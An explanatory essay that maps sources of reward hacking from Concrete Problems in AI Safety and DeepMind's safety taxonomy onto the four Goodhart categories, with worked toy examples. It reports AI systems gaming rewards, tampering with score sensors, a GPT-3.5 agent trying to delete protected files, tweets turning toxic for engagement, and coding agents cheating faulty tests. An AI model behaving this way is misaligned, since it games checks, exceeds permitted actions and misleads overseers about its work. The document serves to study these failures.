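# How machine learning classifications of reward hacking compare with the four Goodhart categories

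## Reward hacking, the four Goodhart categories and how two classifications are compared

Reward hacking happens when a machine learning system earns a high score on the reward its designers gave it but fails to do what they wanted. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case from a boat-racing video game, where the boat spun in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the track. Researchers have sorted these failures by where the fault came from, by which part of the reward process the system exploited, and by what was wrong with the reward. Scott Garrabrant and David Manheim instead sort by the mechanism through which a measure diverges from what it was supposed to measure, and their four categories apply to school exams and bounty schemes as much as to AI.

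### Rewards, policies and proxies

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it to a child learning to ride a bicycle, who tries things, falls and adjusts without being given a theory of balance. The learner, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) writes it as R(x, u), for a state x and an action u. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

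Suppose a household robot has sixty minutes of battery and two dirty rooms to clean (a variation on an example from Skalse and colleagues). To its designer, a minute of cleaning is worth 2 points in the kitchen and 1 in the attic. These values define the true objective, written U*. But she accidentally swaps the numbers in the code, so the robot earns 1 point a minute in the kitchen and 2 in the attic. The swapped values define the proxy, written U, which is the measurable quantity that training optimizes in place of the true objective. A policy here is a way of dividing up the hour.

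The robot starts idle, and training moves the policy in whatever direction raises U fastest, which is two extra minutes in the attic for every extra minute in the kitchen. Both scores rise until the hour is full, when the robot spends 40 minutes in the attic and 20 in the kitchen, for a U of 100 and a U* of 80. After that, training can raise U only by moving minutes from the kitchen to the attic, and each minute moved adds 1 to U and takes 1 away from U*. At the end, the robot spends the whole hour in the attic, with a U of 120 and a U* of 60. Training on the same faulty reward function therefore raises U* until the hour is full and lowers it afterwards.

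The robot example is a simplified version of the explanation that *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives for why stronger optimization can backfire. The paper represents all possible policies as a solid with flat faces and each reward function as a direction in that space. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than a right angle apart, early progress on the proxy almost always improves the true reward too. Once the search reaches a face (for the robot, the full hour), it can only move along that face, and moving in the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

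To measure how often this happens, they also built small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random transition tables. They drew true rewards at random and blended each with a second random reward to get proxies at various distances from it. Over 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random and the environments simple, this rate is weak evidence of how often the drop occurs with rewards that people write by hand.

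Skalse and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether improving the proxy could ever make things worse. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies π and π′ in opposite order, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under each function. The robot's 40/20 split and its all-attic hour are such a pair. They prove that when every policy is allowed, including ones that act partly at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless both rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant.

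That standard is very demanding, as they admit, and almost no useful proxy meets it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead uses a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation, and counts a policy as reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. Suppose the base policy is a human cleaner who spends 30 minutes in the kitchen and 10 in the attic, then rests. Her hour is worth 70 by the true objective, so the all-attic robot, at 60, is reward hacking, while the half-trained robot, at 80, isn't. In its broad sense, reward hacking means getting high reward in a way that fails the designer's intent, for whatever reason, and needs no exact threshold.

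The same terms apply to language models. The prompt is the state, the model's answer is the action, and the proxy comes from human ratings, AI labels or programs that check the answer (survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). Developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings and use its output as the reward.

### The four Goodhart categories

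In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone starts using it for control. Garrabrant argued in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that "(at least) four" different mechanisms cause this. With Manheim's help, he developed the idea into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which added subtypes and simple models. The 2018 version is the one people still cite, for instance in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026).

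In their model, a "regulator" wants to achieve a goal G but can only act on a metric M. (G and M are the same as U* and U.) The regulator can select, by allowing only states of the system where M is at least some threshold c, or intervene, by changing something in the system. Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent.

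Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. In the model, the proxy M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A state with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has favorable noise, so on average its G is lower than its M suggests. *New paper* (2018), the announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, illustrates this with basketball. Height helps, but the best player was only 6'3" (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. A coach who recruits by height still does better than one who recruits at random, but his players are on average less skilled than their heights suggest. The size of the shortfall depends on how large the noise is relative to the real differences in skill.

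Someone who knows how the noise behaves can correct for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, gives an extreme example in which true values cluster around zero (with variance 1) and every reading is exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A reading of 11 then almost certainly means a true value of 1, and a reading of −8 almost certainly means a true value of 2, so the option with the lower reading is the better pick.

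The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all, because the measure never gets any worse. Height was a decent but imperfect guide to skill before the coach started using it, and it still is. Garrabrant's own description gives the objection some support, since he says that regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are not exactly the same. Because the label "regressional" fits every case, it is only informative where noise alone explains the gap between the proxy and the goal.

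Noise alone can do damage, though. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. If the tail is long, meaning huge errors are not so rare, pushing the measure harder can lower the goal. They call this the strong form of the law, to distinguish it from a weak form in which pushing harder is merely useless.

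In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system out of the region where the old relation between proxy and true objective held. The first of its two forms is model insufficiency, in which the regulator learned a simplified relation that was accurate enough in the ordinary range. As a formula, M = G + G′, where G′ is an error that stays small in that range and matters outside it. For example, a gardener might find that each of the first three or four handfuls of fertilizer brings more tomatoes, assume the relation is a straight line, and then apply forty. The true relation was curved from the start, but too slightly over the first few handfuls for her to notice.

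The other way is a change of regime. Here the regulator may have the ordinary relation exactly right, but a different one holds past some boundary a:

- G = M + x, when M is at most a
- G = M + y, when M is above a

Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can handle, so the link between the reading and the storm damage changes at that point. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m), seems to fit here too, though Garrabrant uses him to illustrate extremal Goodhart in general. Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk, so the usual link between height and basketball ability did not apply to him.

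Garrabrant illustrates how extremal Goodhart differs from plain noise with a scatter of points on a page. The proxy (left to right) and the true objective (bottom to top) are correlated, but all the points lie inside a large circle centred on zero. Out of ten points, the one with the highest proxy will probably have a good true value, but out of an astronomically large number, it will lie at the circle's rightmost edge, where the true objective is zero. Without the circle, this reversal disappears, while the regressional shortfall remains.

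Causal Goodhart starts when the regulator intervenes. In the example from *Embedded Agency*, you can find rain by looking for days when people carry umbrellas, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain. Garrabrant's test for the category is whether the problem goes away if you only pick out a world where the proxy is high, instead of making the proxy high yourself. The problem doesn't require ignorance, since a planner with a perfectly accurate map of wind speeds can still make the map inaccurate by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

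Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms:

- *Shared cause.* Some factor X drives both the goal and the metric, and the regulator pushes X to its maximum. Whatever relation remains between goal and metric comes from their separate errors. Suppose a teacher gives two tests with correlated scores and then drills general test-taking skill. Both scores may go up, but a mark on one test now tells her less about the mark on the other.
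- *Intermediary.* The goal affects X, X affects the metric, and the regulator sets X. Parents want their child free of infection, and they watch the thermometer. A fever drug brings the temperature down, and the reading with it, while the infection carries on.
- *Metric manipulation.* The regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades in the book. Nobody learns anything.

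The same misunderstanding can cause a different category of failure if the regulator only selects. A regulator who overlooks a second cause of the metric and picks the high scorers gets a worse regressional failure, or an extremal one, but not a causal one. Garrabrant wrote in 2017 that he couldn't think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart.

Adversarial Goodhart brings in the second agent, who has different goals. In adversarial misalignment, that agent acts first, knowing which metric the regulator will select on. The model is:

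- Mᵣ = Gᵣ + X, for the regulator
- Mₐ = Gₐ · X, for the agent

X is the noise in the regulator's metric, Mᵣ. The agent favours states where X and its own goal are both high. When the regulator later selects for a high Mᵣ, it favours a high X and therefore also the agent's goal. Email spam works roughly like this. Spammers find out which words a filter treats as signs of honest mail and pack their messages with them, even though the filter's owner offers them no reward for doing so.

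In a cobra effect, the regulator does offer an incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about British authorities in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The bounty adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent already wanted: new goal = old goal + Mᵣ. Breeding cobras is the normal version, because the breeders change what causes the metric. In the non-causal version, agents only select. If an insurer pays a hospital by its survival rate, the hospital can raise that rate by turning away the sickest patients, without treating anyone differently.

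The same act can fall into different categories depending on who the regulator is. The teacher who changes grades is an example of causal Goodhart if she is the regulator. If she works for a school that judges her by those grades, the same forgery is adversarial, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out in a footnote. Anyone who applies the scheme to a trained AI system has to decide whether the system is the regulator or an agent the regulator judges.

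The regressional, extremal and causal categories describe how a proxy fails, while the adversarial category describes who makes it fail. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this mixture makes it hard to show that the categories are mutually exclusive or cover every case. Manheim replied that every failure with several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, every adversarial case should also fit one of the other three categories. He and Garrabrant also say in their paper that the forms of failure often occur together.

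*Embedded Agency* adds that the four categories appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. It warns against assuming that a fix for some of them also fixes the rest. It also leaves open whether an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal is an extremal case, a causal case or a fifth type.

### Comparing two classifications

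Two classifications agree if they group the same cases together, whatever names they give the groups. In a new version of the cleaning robot example, the robot's reward comes from a ceiling camera that counts visible dirt. The table below lists six invented ways this could go wrong, with labels from several invented classifications. Comparing the label columns two at a time shows which classifications agree.

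| Failure | What did it touch? | Who repairs it? | Which object? | Visible at a glance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps crumbs under the rug | Room | Owner | Dirt | No |
| Sweeps crumbs behind the sofa | Room | Owner | Dirt | No |
| Throws out a plant that sheds leaves | Room | Owner | Plant | Yes |
| Hangs a cloth over the camera | Equipment | Technician | Camera | Yes |
| Turns the camera to the wall | Equipment | Technician | Camera | Yes |
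| Edits the stored score | Equipment | Technician | Score | No |

Two classifications **line up** when their categories match one to one. "What did it touch?" and "Who repairs it?" line up and differ only in their category names, because the Room cases are exactly the Owner cases and the Equipment cases are exactly the Technician cases.

One classification **refines** another when each of its categories falls inside a single category of the other. "Which object?" refines "What did it touch?" because Dirt and Plant fall inside Room, and Camera and Score fall inside Equipment. You can translate only from the finer classification to the coarser one. A case in Dirt must also be in Room, but a case in Room could be in either Dirt or Plant.

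Two classifications **cut across** each other when some categories in each contain cases from more than one category of the other. Room contains both crumbs that nobody can see and a plant that is obviously missing. The Yes column contains the plant, which is in Room, and the covered camera, which is in Equipment, so you can't infer either label from the other.

Two schemes can cut across each other without either being wrong. Combining "What did it touch?" with "Visible at a glance?" gives exactly the four groups under "Which object?", so each carries information that the other lacks. The philosopher Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, defends crosscutting categories in science generally, against the view that genuine scientific categories must nest inside each other. His example is parasites and insects. Fleas are both, tapeworms are only parasites, and flies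 are only insects. Biologists have good uses for both categories.

Real schemes can also be finer than each other in some places and coarser in others, so it helps to compare them category by category. *Agreeing to disagree* (Cheng, Franz and colleagues, 2017) does this when merging taxonomies. It allows five relations between any two categories: the two are the same, the first includes the second, the second includes the first, they partly overlap, or they share nothing. Of these, only partial overlap counts as cutting across.

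The Goodhart categories need one more rule, because a single failure can involve several mechanisms, and regressional noise is nearly always one of them. If any trace of noise were enough for the regressional label, every machine learning category would fall under both regressional and another Goodhart category, and the comparison would be worthless. It is more useful to label each failure by the mechanism without which it would not have happened. If two mechanisms were both necessary, the case gets both labels and is weak evidence that the two classifications cut across each other.

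Clean cases are much stronger evidence. Three are enough to show that two categories only partly overlap: one that belongs to both, and one that belongs to each alone. For example, a flea is both an insect and a parasite, a tapeworm is only a parasite, and a fly is only an insect. No number of examples can prove that two categories match exactly, since the next one might belong to only one of them.

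## The sources of reward hacking listed in Concrete Problems in AI Safety (2016)

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended harmful behavior. One of them is reward hacking. Most of the paper's examples use a fictional robot that cleans an office.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that wrong rewards come from a few general causes, rather than from individual designers' mistakes that a better choice of reward would fix. It lists six: partially observed goals, complicated systems, abstract rewards, Goodhart's law, feedback loops and environmental embedding. These are reasons why a good reward is hard to build. Garrabrant's four categories, published a year later, are ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, so there is no particular reason to expect the two lists to match.

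How we label the robot's failures depends on whether we treat the robot as the designer's tool or as a second agent. It makes more sense to treat its actions as the designer's own interventions, and to keep "adversarial" for people or systems with aims of their own. A robot that learned only from its reward has no earlier goal, unlike the cobra breeders, who had goals of their own before the bounty. Amodei and colleagues do say that a learning system has, in some sense, an adversarial relationship with its reward function, but if that were enough for the label, every reward hack would be adversarial.

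### Partially observed goals

In most reinforcement learning systems, the agent receives its reward directly, even if it can observe only part of its environment. But a cleaning robot in a real office can check whether the floor is clean only through its camera, so the designer might reward it for seeing few messes.

Suppose the office has twenty messes and the camera misses one in ten at random. A robot that cleans everything it sees leaves about two messes behind and gets a perfect score. This is regressional Goodhart, because a low count is partly due to a clean floor and partly due to messes the camera happened to miss. A camera that missed fewer messes would make the score more accurate.

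The robot could also close its eyes, leave all twenty messes, and still get a perfect score. A better camera would not help. This is causal Goodhart because, in ordinary records, the floor is mostly clean when the camera sees no mess, and that correlation breaks only when the robot produces the empty view itself. The same is true of two of the paper's other examples, in which the robot covers messes with something it can't see through or hides from people so they can't tell it about new ones.

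In theory, there is always a reward that depends only on the robot's actions and observations and is equivalent to the true objective. It would have to track how clean the office probably is, given everything the robot has done and seen. A robot that closed its eyes in a dirty office would still be scored as if the office were dirty. But such a reward often depends on long histories of actions and observations, and Amodei and colleagues call it prohibitively hard to use in practice.

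### Environmental embedding

Something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute an agent's reward, and an agent with enough freedom to act could change it. This is usually called wireheading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a board-game player that tampers with the sensor that counts the score. A robot that only closes its eyes isn't wireheading, because it hasn't changed the machinery that computes its reward. Wireheading is especially worrying when a person is part of the reward process, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

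This is causal, because it is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, like the teacher who changes the grades. *Embedded Agency* left open whether it might be extremal instead. The argument for extremal is that only very unusual policies ever reach the sensor. But contact with the sensor breaks the relation, and a clumsy player that knocked the sensor on the first move would break it too.

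This source is hard to distinguish from partially observed goals. A robot that closes its eyes exploits its limited perception, while cutting the camera's cable looks more like tampering with a sensor. The paper's phrase "disable its vision" could describe either. Both are causal Goodhart, so the four categories don't separate them.

### Complicated systems

A system with more code has more bugs, and a more capable agent has more ways to find them. If each part of a system independently has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that lets the agent raise its reward illegitimately, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 10% with 100 parts and about 63% with 1,000.

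That argument covers only how likely an exploit is. Exploits can work in very different ways, as two of the paper's examples show. In the first, an agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside the video game Super Mario. If it used that code to write itself a high score, the failure would be causal. In the second, a genetic algorithm, which breeds and mutates candidate designs, was supposed to evolve a circuit that kept time, but it produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Nobody had to intervene on the score, because the search only selected among candidates. This failure is closer to extremal, because a regular signal was a fair sign of a timekeeping circuit among ordinary designs but stopped being one for a very odd design.

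So "complicated systems" has no Goodhart category of its own. It is a risk factor for failures in all of them, software bugs included.

### Abstract rewards

A designer has no formula for a concept like "tidy", so she may train a neural network on examples and use it as a reward model. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs constructed so that the network misjudges them. A learned reward may also have absurdly high values along one of its many dimensions, which is enough for an optimizer to exploit it.

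The failure is extremal if training pushes the robot into situations unlike the network's examples and the network gives those situations far too high a score. The failure is adversarial if a competitor prints a pattern on the carpet to fool the robot. Random mistakes in the examples can add regressional error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a causal example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Optimizing against it then yields longer answers that are no better. By Manheim and Garrabrant's stricter definition, whether the failure is causal depends on what the optimizer does, even when the reward model has the same flaw. Picking the top-scoring answer from a set of existing answers is only selection, so the result is a worse regressional failure. Training the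 language model to write longer answers is an intervention, so the failure is causal.

### Goodhart's law as one source among six

Amodei and colleagues use the term "Goodhart's law" for cases where a proxy seems highly correlated with success until something optimizes it strongly. In their example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot's success is normally proportional to how much bleach it uses, and so rewards the robot for using bleach. The robot might then use more bleach than it needs, or pour it down the drain.

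These are two different failures. Suppose an office has five rooms, each room needs one cup of bleach, and the robot earns a point per cup:

| Behavior | Reward | Rooms cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 5 cups on the rooms | 5 | 5 |
| Uses 12 cups on the rooms | 12 | 5 |
| Pours 12 cups down the drain | 12 | 0 |

Using twelve cups of bleach on the rooms is extremal Goodhart. Cleaning increases linearly with bleach use up to five cups and then levels off, and the same plateau would appear in existing records of people who clean with too much bleach. Pouring the bleach away is causal Goodhart, because it raises bleach use without any cleaning.

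One of the paper's proposed remedies, capping the reward, prevents the robot from overusing bleach but not from pouring it down the drain. If the designer caps the reward at five points, the robot gains nothing from using a sixth cup, but it still earns all five points by pouring five cups down the drain. Amodei and colleagues point out that a cap also won't stop the robot from closing its eyes. A cap keeps the robot within the range where the old relation held, but causal failures can happen inside that range.

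"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives another example of causal Goodhart before its list of sources. If the designer rewards the robot for each mess it cleans, the robot may make messes in order to clean them, just as people bred cobras to collect the bounty.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* uses "Goodhart's law" much more narrowly than Garrabrant does. Its use of the term covers roughly his extremal and causal categories and leaves out ordinary noise. Under Garrabrant's later scheme, an agent closing its eyes or tampering with its score sensor is also a Goodhart failure, though the 2016 paper lists these under other headings.

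### Feedback loops

Sometimes part of a reward reinforces itself until it outweighs what the designer wanted to measure. The paper's example is an algorithm that shows popular ads in a larger font. Larger ads get more clicks, and the algorithm treats clicks as a sign of popularity, so an ad that gets lucky for a short time can become permanently dominant. Concrete Problems in AI Safety calls this a special case of Goodhart's law, so the fifth item on its list is a special case of the fourth.

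Take two equally good ads, A and B, and let s be A's share of the displays. An ad's clicks are the number of times people see it multiplied by the chance of a click each time. Suppose the font size is proportional to the ad's share, and the chance of a click is proportional to the font size. Clicks are then proportional to the square of the share. If the algorithm hands out the next round of displays in proportion to clicks, then:

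next share of A = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²)

If A starts at 55% by luck, the squares are 0.3025 for A and 0.2025 for B, so A's next share is 0.3025 / 0.505, or about 60%. It then rises to 69%, 83% and 96%. Each round squares the ratio between the two shares, so even a share of 50.1% grows to 98% in ten rounds.

A feedback loop causes this problem only when it amplifies A's lead. If the next share were proportional to the present share, A would stay at 55%, and if it were proportional to the square root of the present share, A would drift back towards 50%.

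When the ads are equally good, users lose little if A wins. Suppose instead that B is better, and people click on it 20% more often at the same font size. A's starting lead is a ratio of 55 to 45, or 1.22, which is just enough to beat B's advantage of 1.2. After eight rounds A has 99% of the displays, even though it is the worse ad, but if A had started at 54%, B would have won.

#### Whether a fixed relation can describe the loop

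The simplest Goodhart models, such as the one El-Mhamdi and Hoang use, set the measure equal to the goal plus an error with a fixed distribution. These models don't fit the ads example, because when two ads are equally good, usefulness never changes while ad A's share of the clicks rises from 60% to nearly 100%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that tests can miss nonlinear dynamics that an algorithm encounters once deployed.

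You can still get a fixed relation by including the display share. Clicks are then proportional to usefulness times the square of the display share in every round. Manheim and Garrabrant's general setup allows this, because their goal and metric can depend on the whole state of the system. But the formula describes only one round, not how it leads to the next, so you can't use it alone to predict that 55% will turn into 96%.

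Researchers in a field called performative prediction study this missing step. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey it. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model you deploy. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best model for the data that it itself produces, and "performatively optimal" if no other model would do better on the data that the other model produces. A model can be stable without being optimal. Once ad A has all the displays, for example, a model that predicts no clicks for B is always right, and retraining it on new data will never reveal that B is better. (The basic version of the theory has no memory, so the ads need an extension in which the past matters.)

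Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that their subject is more than Goodhart's law restated, because nobody has to manipulate anything. If a navigation app sends every driver down the fastest road, the road fills up and is no longer the fastest. This is a good objection if Goodhart's law means deliberate gaming, but under the four Goodhart categories the crowded road is an ordinary causal case, much like the windmills that slow the wind.

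The ad example is also causal Goodhart. The failure goes away if you count clicks after showing both ads equally often in the same font. It also starts in the first round, when A gets 60% of the clicks despite being no better than B, so the extreme shares at the end don't cause it. One remedy in the 2016 paper is to train the reward function in advance and then freeze it. This would break the feedback loop, but the system could no longer learn that tastes had changed.

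#### Evidence from ads and recommendations

For the ad example, Amodei and colleagues cite *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of ad placement on the search engine Bing. Bing ranks ads by multiplying the advertiser's bid by an estimated chance of a click. The ranking affects what people click on, and those clicks become training data for later models.

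Data from Bottou and colleagues show how misleading click records can be. The second ad on a page got clicks 7.5% of the time when the top ad was predicted to do well, and 6.2% of the time otherwise. But when they also split the pages by the prediction for the second ad, it got fewer clicks below a strong top ad in both groups (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The most likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click more on every ad. A publisher who placed ads below popular ones because of the first two figures would be making a causal Goodhart error with a shared cause. These figures don't measure runaway popularity, however. Bottou and colleagues also mention advertisers who briefly raise their bids to push irrelevant ads up the ranking, which is adversarial Goodhart.

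The evidence for runaway popularity in recommender systems is mostly from models and simulations. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, reports simulations in which popular items become more popular and unpopular ones less so. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models a user's interests as a dynamical system, in which the next state depends on the present one, and analyzes when they drift to extremes. They often do so quickly even when the recommender knows them perfectly. At least within a model that treats users and items as independent, this is good evidence against a regressional explanation, which would attribute the drift to noise. Showing random items and continually adding new ones slows the drift.

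### Feedback loops in language models

A language model can enter a feedback loop after training. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, but its output changes something in the world, and the result comes back to it as new text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes this kind of reward hacking, which happens at inference, from the kind that happens during training.

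In 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues described a failure they called in-context reward hacking. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, describe two of Pan and colleagues' results. GPT-4, acting as a Twitter agent, revised tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. A GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete more of its task. The first agent was refining an output, and the second was refining a policy. Wan and colleagues define the failure as an agent becoming more helpful by its stated objective, but less safe, at a later point in the run than at the start.

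They repeated the tweet experiment with four models and counted the runs in which toxicity tended to rise:

| Model | Runs with rising toxicity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% |

If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half the runs, so the GPT-3.5 figure is less alarming than it looks, although the average upward trend was statistically significant for all four models. GPT-3.5 also judged the engagement, so no real audience took part. In another version, several agents competed, and each round they all saw the most engaging tweet. Toxicity rose in 69% of these runs for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-3.5, both lower than without competition.

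These tweets are a different kind of failure from the ads. An editor who picked the most engaging of a million existing tweets would probably also end up with a nasty one, so the failure doesn't require an intervention. It looks extremal, because mildly engaging tweets are mostly harmless and the most engaging ones often aren't. According to Wan and colleagues, Pan's team also suspected a shift into situations where high reward and low harm no longer go together. Wan and colleagues tested this by allowing more errors in the tools that an agent uses, but the results support the idea only weakly. As the limit rose from zero errors to two, unsafe behavior by GPT-3.5 rose from 10% to 32%, but at three errors it fell to 8%, possibly because the agent gave up. GPT-4 showed no rise.

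In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized language models to win over simulated audiences and found that disinformation increased, even when the models were instructed to be truthful. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and in elections, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more. These increases are relative, so they don't show how common disinformation was to begin with.

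Feedback can also be wrong. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail both. At each turn, a model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program. All six models tested got worse over the turns, often by reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test made sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, though it had kept improving with correct tests. GPT-5's performance fluctuated because it often undid the damage when the next test it saw was correct.

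This case is best described as regressional. The swapped tests are errors in the measure, and a program that passes them fits those errors. Someone who simply chose the program with the most passes from a set of finished programs could make the same mistake. The loop also doesn't amplify itself as the ad loop does. If it did, GPT-5 wouldn't have recovered between turns. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training on examples with wrong feedback. For one version of Qwen3 8B, the number of hacks they identified fell from 855 to 85.

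Researchers now use "in-context reward hacking" for cases with little or no feedback loop through the outside world. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and o1-preview can start gaming specifications just by repeatedly reflecting on their earlier attempts. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flaws in written instructions 50–70% of the time, and having them revise the instructions typically reduced this exploitation by over 90%.

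#### Loops between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a loop that runs through many agents. Teams of coding agents received problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions, which showed which ones had passed. When the record held only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it held a teammate's accepted cheat. The rates varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

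He also built networks of 256 agents in which one planted agent always cheated and each agent could see the code of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread.

As with the ads, earlier events affect later ones. But the ad loop creates the gap between clicks and usefulness, while in Vaid's experiments the faulty test created a gap between score and correctness from the start. The loop only increased the number of agents that exploited the test. Each cheat is an example of causal Goodhart because it raises the test score without making the program correct, and it would still be one if only a single agent cheated.

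### The six sources and the four categories

The table below shows where the examples fall. A dash means that none of the examples above belongs there, which doesn't rule one out.

| Source (2016) | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | Camera misses messes at random | – | Robot closes its eyes | – |
| Complicated systems | – | Clock circuit becomes a radio | Game code rewrites the score | – |
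| Abstract rewards | Random mistakes in the examples | Absurdly high scores in unfamiliar situations | Training lengthens answers | Competitor's pattern on the carpet |
| Goodhart's law | – | Too much bleach on the floor | Bleach down the drain | – |
| Feedback loops | Programs fitted to wrong tests | Engaging tweets turn toxic | Lucky ad takes over | Advertisers bid up irrelevant ads |
| Environmental embedding | – | – | Player tampers with the score sensor | – |

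Most of the sources listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* only partly overlap with any one Goodhart category. For example, a robot closing its eyes is a case of both partially observed goals and causal Goodhart, but random camera misses belong only to the first and tampering with the score sensor only to the second. Environmental embedding is the exception, since all its examples are causal. If the robot counted as an agent with its own goals, every source would also fall under adversarial Goodhart, but the sources would still be split across the other three categories.

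## Specification, robustness and assurance, and Krakovna and Kumar's mapping onto Goodhart categories

Amodei and colleagues asked why a good reward is hard to build. Two years later, in the first post on DeepMind's safety research blog in September 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues sorted AI safety problems more broadly, into specification, robustness and assurance. They felt that the three areas "cover a sufficiently wide spectrum to provide a useful categorisation", according to the announcement, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*.

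Specification means giving a system the right purpose, robustness means building it to cope with disturbances, and assurance means being able to understand, monitor and control it. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates the division with a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt. If the robot learns to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever, that is a specification problem. If it breaks a vase because it never met one in training, that is a robustness problem. Assurance covers whether people can interpret what the robot is doing and safely turn it off. Reward hacking belongs under specification, and the page for ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* workshop, which was built around this division, lists it there.

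The division also distinguishes three descriptions of what a system is for. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain them with a robot that has to move a mug:

- The ideal specification is what the designer wants. The mug should arrive in good time, and neither it nor anything else should break.
- The design specification is the objective she actually builds in, such as a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place.
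- The revealed specification is what the robot turns out to do.

The ideal specification is the true objective U*, and the design specification is the proxy U. The robot can fail because U is a bad stand-in for U*, or because its behavior doesn't follow U.

### The test in AI Safety Gridworlds

A simpler version of the division appeared a year earlier. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small game boards, at most ten squares by ten, on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent receives a reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures what the designers want. A board poses a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical.

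On one board, the agent should water tomatoes, which dry out at random, and its reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent steps onto the bucket square, a bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered. The hidden function counts the tomatoes that are actually watered, so this is a specification problem. Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to use the bucket.

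On another board, the agent has to cross a lake of lava, and reaching the far side raises its score on both functions. The bridge in the test is one square away from where it was in training. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava. The reward was correct, so this is a robustness problem.

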